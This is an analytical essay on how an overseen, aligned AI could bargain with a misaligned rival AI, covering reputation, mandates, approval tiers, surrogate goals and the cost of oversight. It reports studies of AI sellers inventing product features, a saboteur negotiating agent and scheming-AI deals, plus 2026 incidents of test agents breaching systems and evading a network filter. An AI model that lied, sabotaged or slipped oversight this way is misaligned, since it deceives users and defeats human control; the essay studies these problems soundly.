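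Under competition, between 63% and 80% of the features the models added to their listings were false, despite instructions to be honest. When AI buyers saw an honest listing and one with invented features for the same product, they chose the false listing at least 80% of the time, and one model did so almost every time. Without a reputation system, an honest seller would lose customers in this market.

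Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation in each round by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the seller's complaint rate, r its current reputation between 0 and 1, and c the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 7.5%, covers mistaken complaints, so a seller with complaints from 6% of its customers loses nothing. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as a seller with no reputation. Yang and colleagues made the penalty steeper for trusted sellers because they assume that customers examine those sellers' claims less closely.

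Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89% to 96% under the alternatives. But the penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when a drop in reputation also triggered a note asking them to reconsider the possible cause. When the note stayed in memory, the share of false additions fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without memory, the models started inventing features again once their reputation recovered.

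The models therefore behaved like Gauthier's straightforward maximisers, which are honest only while honesty benefits them. The study can't show whether buyers would choose to reward trustworthy sellers, because the simulation's rules make sales rise with reputation. It does suggest that a reputation system needs a reliable source of complaints and sellers that connect their losses with their conduct.

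A more capable liar could exploit the allowance by keeping complaints against it just below the limit. When Yang and colleagues told a model to try this, it lied too much and lost its reputation. They calculated that a perfectly rational seller would escape the penalty, though it would mislead only about 2% of buyers. That figure rose to 12.5% when mistaken complaints were four times as common. A misaligned rival would probably behave more like the rational seller than like the models in the experiment.

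### Trusting the right partner and still failing to agree

A good reputation helps an aligned AI only if its partners act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents negotiate 20 projects, one after another. For each project, the agents had to settle five issues, such as budget and location, and four of the five agents had to accept the deal. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each project, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and they carried only these ratings into the next negotiation.

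By the fifth project in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest rating in at least 82.5% of assessments. But the ratings led to significantly more agreements only when the agents also received advice on how to use them. The table shows how often Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in a second setting, where one of the four honest agents was a hard bargainer. Without ratings, it reached one 45.5% of the time.

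| How agents rated each other | Ratings only | Same ratings, with advice | Advice from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula based on counts of good and bad conduct | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| A fixed set of five measures | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the agreements an AI loses by not using its trust as well as it could. The gap here was at least 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, which is the difference between the first two columns of figures. Random ratings with the same advice brought no significant improvement, so the advice wasn't enough by itself.

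Every project had a possible deal that would benefit all four honest agents, and they could have passed it without the saboteur. But agents sometimes rejected offers from partners they trusted, hoping for better terms later. Others voted against a deal because they expected the saboteur to reject it and assumed it would fail.

The benefit also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok, but trust raised Gemini's agreement rate by at most 16 points in the second setting and made no significant difference in the first. Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because others either reached agreement almost every time or often accepted deals worse for them than no deal.

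The saboteur obstructed the talks throughout, which gave the others plenty of evidence against it. A rival that cooperated for 19 projects and betrayed its partners on the last would be much harder to identify. The experiment also measured how the honest agents did as a group, so it doesn't show whether the most trusted agent gets a larger share.

### The rival's own handicaps

Research on deals with misaligned AIs usually focuses on whether humans can make credible offers, but it also shows why such an AI would have trouble finding partners. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. It suggests paying these AIs to reveal their misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report security flaws. The main purpose would be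 to prevent a more capable AI from taking over later.

An early misaligned AI could side either with humans or with a later misaligned AI. Redwood thinks humans have a large advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly. The later AI may not exist yet, and the early AI can't be sure the later one would share its goals or reward its help. An aligned AI could therefore recruit misaligned AIs as allies against a misaligned rival.

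A rival AI that hides its goals has to give up most open negotiations, because if it reveals those goals, its developers may learn enough to retrain it or shut it down before it gets anything in return. It can still offer deals in secret, but its partners then have to worry about what else it is concealing.

AIs also aren't legal persons, so neither the rival nor its partner can sue the other for breaking a contract. Redwood proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money for an AI and represent its interests. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, thinks AIs should be able to own property and make contracts, as corporations do. He argues that without cooperative options, an AI that wants power is left with uncooperative ones.

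The rival may also be unable to prove its good faith. It can immediately demonstrate a hidden ability or point out a security flaw, but nobody can quickly verify that it has stopped sabotaging research or won't try to seize power. Redwood would hold back most of the payment until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would have a reason to want humans to remain in control, since its payment would depend on their doing so.

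Humans also have a credibility problem, because developers often put AIs in simulated situations without telling them, so an AI may suspect that an offer is another test. Transformer reported an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked. When they offered a deal, which could include a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose, Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass Claude's objections on to Fish. This is limited evidence from an old model, but it suggests that an offer doesn't always need to be expensive.

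Most of these handicaps would matter less to a rival as powerful as the aligned AI. Such a rival might control its own factories and data centres, pay partners in advance and not need courts, but its promises would still be hard to believe.

### Stopping an unscrupulous minority

Allies can improve an aligned AI's bargaining terms and also help it stop a rival. Christiano argues in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that a large coalition can stop an unscrupulous minority instead of copying its strategy. An aligned AI with an equally powerful rival can do this only if it finds enough allies to form a majority.

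Suppose ten parties hold 10 units each, and one of them plans to take 2 units from each of the others. Stopping it would require 9 units in total. If the other nine split this equally, each gives up 1 unit to save 2. But each would prefer to let the others contribute, and none would spend 9 units alone to save its own 2. A coalition against the taker therefore depends on promises to contribute, which are easier to arrange among parties that trust one another.

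An unscrupulous party can try to stop others from forming a coalition against it by hiding its plans, attacking before they organise, or bribing some of them to stay out. A coalition that forms only after the first attack may be too late if that attack is decisive.

### The deal in AI 2027

One of the two endings of AI 2027 includes a deal between an aligned AI and a misaligned one. In this "slowdown" ending, the leading American company, OpenBrain, loses its lead because it prioritizes alignment, but it has five times as much computing power as its Chinese competitor and gradually moves ahead again. By February 2028, its AI makes research on AI algorithms 200 times faster than it would be without AI, compared with 150 times for the Chinese AI.

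In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs both eventually become superintelligent. The American one is aligned with a committee of company leaders and government officials, while the Chinese one is misaligned. They make a deal in which the Chinese AI cooperates now in return for some resources in the depths of space. People on Earth give up very little under this deal.

The aligned AI gets these favourable terms, according to the story, because the Chinese AI is less capable and has less computing power. Its advantage therefore comes mainly from its stronger position, as the Nash formula would predict, rather than from trust won by its constraints. Trust still matters because the misaligned AI has to cooperate before it can use distant resources, and it would have little reason to do so if it expected the Americans to cheat. Earlier in the story, the two governments fail to agree on a treaty,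 partly because neither believes technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty.

In the AI Futures Project's later story, Elara-3's side was also the stronger one but got only a quarter of space. Each result follows from what the writers assumed about power and fear, so neither story is evidence about how such negotiations would really end.

### Last deals, patient deceivers and rivals that need nobody

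Like retaliation, reputation works only if there are later deals. Suppose the rival could gain 15 units by breaking a promise, and being the more trusted side is worth 9 units in each later bargain. The rival would have a reason to keep its word only if it expected at least two more such bargains.

In one large, final deal, partners would have to judge an AI's disposition directly, as Gauthier's argument requires, but inspection can't yet reveal it reliably. The aligned AI's principals would also be more tempted than usual to cancel the deal. A record of honouring small deals might therefore lead others to trust them too much.

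The rival could also build a false reputation. Suppose a partner thinks it equally likely that an AI always keeps its promises or breaks half of them. After ten kept promises, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that it always keeps them. But a patient deceiver would also keep all ten and then break the eleventh, so the record does nothing to rule one out.

Finally, a rival may be strong enough to win without partners. In the earlier example, the country's support was worth 24 units because it could change the probability of winning a fight by 40 percentage points. If the rival would win 97% of the time with the country against it and 99% with the country on its side, the country's support would be worth only 1.2 units. Redwood Research warns that a powerful AI that always wants more resources would ignore an offer and try to take over. Trust is therefore most useful to an aligned AI early on, while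 its potential allies are still strong enough to affect the outcome.

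## How to design safety measures that cost less in bargaining

Principals can recover much of what their AI loses in a negotiation by changing when and how they exercise control, without giving it up. Most of these changes keep the AI correctable, but each creates a weakness a rival could exploit.

### Mandates

Slow approval weakens an aligned AI's bargaining position most when people have to read every counteroffer, as in the example where a nine-hour procedure left the AI with about 10 of 100 units. The principals can remove that wait by giving their AI a mandate before the talks. Suppose they let it accept or propose any split that gives it at least 40 units. It can then answer within the hour, as its rival does, and expect about 50.

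The AI may accept as little as 40, but it should still try for more. A rival that learned of this limit would have a reason to offer 40 and wait. Principals should therefore keep a limit secret if it is below the share they expect the AI to get, and publish it if it is above that share, because a minimum of 60 that the rival believes can raise the AI's share.

A mandate covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. If it judges offers only by the number of orbital sites, for example, the rival can offer 55 sites that get little sunlight. A mandate should also exclude terms that permanently fix how the resources are used, so that the principals can still decide later what they want.

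A mandate can also become outdated during the talks. Suppose the rival arms itself, so that a fight is now worth 15 units to the aligned AI and 45 to the rival. The Nash formula now gives the AI 35 units, but its mandate forbids it to accept less than 40. The principals could instead have authorised any deal worth at least 10 units more than a fight. The limit would still start at 40, but would fall to 25 once the rival had armed. However, the AI itself would then have to estimate what a fight is worth, and a deceived or misaligned AI could set the limit too low.

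### Approval that depends on how reversible a step is

Some steps will always be too important to leave to a mandate. Principals can limit their review to these steps by asking how hard each one would be to undo.

| Step | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Proposing or rejecting terms within the mandate | Nobody, but the AI keeps a record |
| Occupying an empty site, or signing a trade deal that lapses after a month | One official on duty |
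| Dividing sites permanently, revealing a secret or dismantling a defence | All the principals, however long they need |

This helps more when the slow procedure applies less often. Suppose the rival always replies within an hour, while the aligned AI needs one hour without approval and nine with it. If neither side can predict which counteroffers will need approval, the AI's average reply time determines its share.

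| Counteroffers that need approval | Average reply time | Aligned AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 hours | 10% |
| Half | 5 hours | 17% |
| One in ten | 1.8 hours | 36% |
| One in a hundred | 1.1 hours | 48% |

Exempting the easier half of counteroffers from approval gains the AI only 7 units. Most of the benefit comes from requiring approval for at most one in ten counteroffers, so principals have to define "irreversible" narrowly.

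The rival will try to influence that classification. It could add an irreversible clause to each of its offers, so that every answer needs a full vote. The AI can avoid this by striking out the clause and replying to the rest. A more dangerous tactic is to ask for many small concessions that are each easy to undo. An AI that gives up 30 sites one at a time, without approval, may be unable to get them back. The rules therefore need to keep a running total of concessions and, for instance, require a vote whenever the AI has conceded five sites since the last vote.

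Whether an action is reversible also depends on how the rival responds. The AI can leave an empty site it has occupied, but it can't undo an attack that the occupation provokes.

### Slow cancellation and immediate shutdown

A veto before a deal can strengthen the AI's bargaining position, while an easy override afterwards makes its promises less valuable to the rival. Principals can therefore take as long as they need to ratify a deal and then make it hard for themselves to cancel, for example by requiring a public vote and three months' notice. If they owe the rival 30 sites in equal monthly deliveries over a year, the notice period guarantees it another 7.5 sites after any decision to cancel. If such rules raise the rival's estimate of the chance of delivery from 0.7 to 0.9, the AI can offer 33 sites instead of 43.

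The principals can keep the power to shut down the AI at any moment, as long as they can deliver what they promised without it. Otherwise, they could cancel a deal by shutting down the AI, and the rival would discount their promises. So a human agency or a successor AI has to take over the deliveries after a shutdown, and principals should avoid promises about the AI's own future behaviour, which nobody else can keep.

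The drawback of a notice period is that principals can't quickly leave a bad deal. If they discover that the rival deceived them, they lose 7.5 sites during three months' notice. They could allow immediate suspension when independent arbitrators find fraud, but the rival would have to trust the arbitrators not to find fraud whenever the principals regretted a deal. Notice doesn't help with concessions that take effect at once, such as revealing a secret. For those, a waiting period before ratification is the only protection.

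### Keeping the rival away from overseers

A rival that can't get good terms from the AI may try to persuade or frighten the AI's principals instead. The principals can make this harder by never dealing with the rival directly. The rival would send its proposals to the AI, and the people who vote on them would see only a written summary. The principals could also keep the voters' names secret, replace some of them regularly and appoint successors in advance.

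Limits on length and speed may provide much of the protection, since they removed the AI's lead over coached debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the AI already had a mandate, a one-page limit and a day's delay would barely weaken its bargaining position, because they would affect only the final vote.

The drawback is that the overseers would then learn about the talks mainly from the AI they oversee. If that AI has misunderstood the overseers, or has goals of its own, the rival may be the only party with both the evidence and a motive to expose it. Principals could let the rival submit evidence to inspectors who can check it but have no vote on the deal. They could also have a second AI write its own summary from the full record, although a copy of the same model would probably share its faults.

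### Silence and training against fraud

An AI that refuses to lie loses little in bargaining if it is allowed to withhold information and is hard to deceive. But it must still answer its own principals fully, so developers would have to test whether a model that learns to withhold information from opponents also starts withholding it from overseers.

Fraud may cause the larger loss, as when Claude Opus 4.8 paid for a worthless membership. Developers could train a model to resist fraud by having it practise against forged price quotes, invented customers and suppliers that disappear after payment.

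They would also have to include honest offers, because a model that rejects everything never gets cheated. Suppose an offer is worth 50 units if sincere and nothing if fraudulent, and fighting is worth 30. If the AI can't investigate further, it should accept whenever it thinks the chance of fraud is below 40%. A model that turned down anything suspicious would end up in fights it had good reason to avoid.

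### Surrogate goals

None of these measures makes a threat less harmful if the rival carries it out. A surrogate goal is meant to do this. Principals give their AI an extra goal so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of something people care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later.

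In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent, Alice, who might face death threats. She changes her own goals so that she also cares a great deal about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still give in, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere.

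The same idea works in the earlier example, where the rival threatens to wreck the principals' property. If the rival did so, the principals would lose 40 units and the rival 10. Suppose the rival could instead threaten to burn 10 of its own units, and the principals make their AI respond to that threat exactly as it would to the threat against their property. The rival then has the same chance of getting its way with either threat, and loses the same 10 units if it carries out either one.

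| | Rival threatens the property | Rival threatens to burn its own units |
|---|---|---|
| Split if the AI concedes (aligned AI : rival) | 35:65 | 35:65 |
| Result if the rival carries out the threat | −40, −10 | 0, −10 |
| Principals' average if talks fail 5% of the time | 31 | 33 |
| Principals' average if talks fail 20% of the time | 20 | 28 |

The surrogate goal prevents the damage that would occur if talks failed, but the principals still lose the 15 units to the threat. It is therefore most useful when talks are likely to fail or the damage would be enormous.

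It also reduces the danger of never conceding. If a failed threat doesn't harm the principals, never conceding is better than always conceding as long as the rival makes its threat in fewer than three in ten cases. Otherwise, the limit is one in six. The AI would have to refuse both kinds of threat equally, or the rival would choose the kind that worked better.

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If burning units cost the rival much less than wrecking property, the rival would make more threats. If the AI took threats to burn units less seriously, the rival would go back to threatening the property, and might also punish the principals for trying to weaken its position. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests slightly favouring the rival, to compensate it for the risk that the AI won't take the new threat seriously. In the example, the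 AI might respond to the burning of 9.5 units as it would to a threat that cost the rival 10.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 as the safe Pareto improvement (a Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and hurts nobody). It is a change to how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The parties don't have to agree on what split would be fair or who would have won.

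*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or to swerve. Before playing, they agree to write their choices on paper and let these written choices determine what they actually do and what they pay each other.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with the agreement |
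|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the last column is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons as before to dare or swerve. But no outcome is worse for anyone, and most are better.

The extra payoffs come from player 2's option to concede completely, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this voluntarily, because swerving is always better. Under the agreement, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 of the 8 units to player 2 in return. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 probability of the crash, and otherwise both swerve.

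Another method keeps the parties' demands the same and changes only what happens when those demands are incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will otherwise trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both keep their demands, but if they can't agree, they struggle for control without the device. They might also simulate a war and abide by the result.

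### Why surrogate goals may not work for an overseen AI

A rival will threaten the surrogate goal only if it believes that the AI cares about that goal. Baumann hopes that advanced AIs could prove this by letting others inspect or simulate them. But such proof isn't enough if the AI is corrigible. When the rival threatens to burn its own money, the principals know that this would hurt nobody, so they have good reason to overrule their AI's concession. A rival that foresees this will threaten the property instead. Likewise, a simulated war is pointless if the loser's principals can refuse to hand over real resources. A surrogate goal, like a promise or a policy of never conceding, therefore has to bind the principals too.

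Rules that keep an AI corrigible could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers an AI whose developers forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. This is risky, because a misaligned AI might describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal, or make sure that nobody was available to ask. Principals could avoid the problem by approving a surrogate goal before the talks begin.

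Making conflict less harmful may encourage both sides to demand more. A rival that would have settled for 50 units when failure meant ruin might hold out for 60 if both sides have agreed to simulate a war instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to join such an agreement only if joining doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. This is hard to check because a party might have chosen its demands with the agreement already in mind.

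The parties must also choose one improvement from many, and each will prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 options. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements considerably more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one. If the parties fail to agree, they simply play the original game.

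Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds the problem of private information: the principals may not know exactly how hard it would be for the rival to wreck their property. To be sure the rival prefers the harmless threat, they have to make it clearly easier to carry out, which improves the rival's bargaining position.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build surrogate goals into real models. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the burning version, it threatens to burn the money the rumours would have cost. They wanted models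 to give in equally often to both kinds of threat.

Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Splitting the task into three separate requests worked much better. The model first checked whether the message contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten message. In the last step, it couldn't see that the original threat was harmless. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, matched the responses slightly better still.

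However, fine-tuning had more side effects than the three-step method. Oesterheld and colleagues also gave the models 1,216 situations in which someone might burn money without making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by 1 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. An AI with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste its principals' resources on preventing people from burning money when there is no threat.

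The experiments used old models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in to a threat or refuse. Before the researchers adjusted the prompts, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, and some models seemed never to give in. The experiments show that developers can make a model treat two threats alike, but they don't show that a rival would believe the model does this or would choose the harmless threat.

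### Learning when to ask

Mandates and approval tiers set in advance which steps need a human. An AI might also learn from experience which steps do. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI that decides at each step whether to act or ask, while a human decides at the same time whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change or stop an action only if the AI asks and the human has chosen to oversee.

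Their main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy does no harm. If the AI benefits from acting instead of asking at some step, the human can't be worse off as a result, provided that:

1. There is a single shared score that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever only that player changes its behaviour. Game theorists call this a Markov potential game.
2. Apart from this shared score, the human doesn't benefit from being asked.

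This is true because, if the AI gains by acting, the shared score rises by the same amount. The human's payoff is the shared score plus a remainder, and the second condition prevents the remainder from falling. So the human's payoff can't fall either.

Both conditions hold if the AI and the human have identical rewards, but then the theorem is nearly trivial, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. The harder case is an AI whose goals differ slightly from the human's. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, Overman and Bayati show that the human's loss can't exceed 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. With γ at 0.99, this limit is 400κ, so in a long negotiation it allows a large loss even when the goals differ only slightly.

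Overman and Bayati also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the AI and one as the human, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI asked the human at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones. If an AI asked about 4% of its counteroffers in a negotiation, it would get about 43 units under the reply-time formula, compared with 10 if it asked about all of them.

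A real negotiation would be harder. No human took part in the test, and the simulation guaranteed a safe next step whenever the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw. The test also had no opponent, and a real one would try to make risky steps look safe. Because the AI decides when to ask, this arrangement doesn't protect against an AI that doesn't want to be corrected.

### When it pays to loosen a constraint

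Some loss may remain after all these changes, and principals may consider dropping a constraint altogether. They might let their AI sign permanent deals without a vote, or train it to bluff. Suppose this raises the AI's share from s to s′, but also raises the chance that the AI is in fact misaligned from p to p′. If a misaligned AI secures nothing for its principals, loosening the constraint pays only if

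(1 − p′) × s′ > (1 − p) × s.

Loosening can raise p in more than one way. Training an AI only for profit can make it less honest, as in the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. And when people stop checking an AI's decisions, they have fewer chances to find and fix a fault in its goals.

The table starts from a share of 0.40 and a 5% chance of misalignment. The last column assumes that a misaligned AI does additional harm equal in value to the whole prize.

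| Share after loosening (s′) | Highest acceptable p′ if a misaligned AI yields nothing | Highest acceptable p′ if it also does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.45 | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.50 | 24% | 11.3% |

Assuming that a misaligned AI yields nothing also ignores the purpose of the constraint. If oversight lets principals stop a misaligned AI and fall back on a fight worth 0.30, but they would get nothing from a misaligned AI without oversight, the acceptable p′ for a share of 0.42 drops to about 6%.

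There is still a good case for loosening some constraints. If slow approval cuts the AI's share from a half to a tenth, dropping it is worthwhile under the first version of the calculation as long as p′ stays below 81%, so principals would be foolish to insist on it. Some constraints also weaken the AI's bargaining position while adding little safety, like the approval prompts at which human testers let most dangerous commands through. If removing a constraint leaves p unchanged and the constraint wouldn't have caught a misaligned AI, any increase in the share is a gain. A settlement that divides most of the solar system may also be permanent, so principals who bargain badly out of caution may be unable to make up for it later.

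But principals should compare loosening with the best version of the constraint. Suppose a mandate has already raised the AI's share from 0.10 to 0.45 without affecting p. Removing human approval completely might then add another 0.05, which is worthwhile only if p′ stays below 14.5%.

### Developers' positions and the incidents of 2026

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic favours keeping the constraints for now. It acknowledges that accepting oversight can have drawbacks, because an AI that never resists human control won't resist even when it would be right to. Anthropic hopes these drawbacks are small, admits that they might not be, and accepts them because people can't yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough. It expects to give AI more autonomy as trust grows. In terms of the calculation, Anthropic argues that nobody can yet put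 a reliable limit on p′, not that the gain from s to s′ would be small.

However, Anthropic has loosened a constraint on itself. Semafor and Transformer reported in February 2026 that it had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competitive pressure changed this commitment, but has not so far changed Anthropic's position on its models.

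Several incidents in 2026 make a low estimate of p harder to defend. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

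These incidents show that developers can't yet predict what their models will do with little supervision, but they don't provide a figure for p. The agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked. An AI that breaks rules to do well in a test doesn't necessarily have long-run goals that humans don't share. Still, a principal who wants to loosen a constraint for two extra units in a hundred has to be confident that p′ is below 9.5%, and nobody can currently measure it that precisely. The agents at Hugging Face also acted together, so principals can't assume that spreading a negotiation over many copies of an AI spreads the risk.

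A supporter of loosening constraints could answer that all these agents were already under constraints, which evidently didn't stop them. That is a fair objection to relying on a network filter or a supposedly isolated test, but a weaker one to keeping the power to shut an AI down, which OpenAI used when it stopped the affected training run in September.
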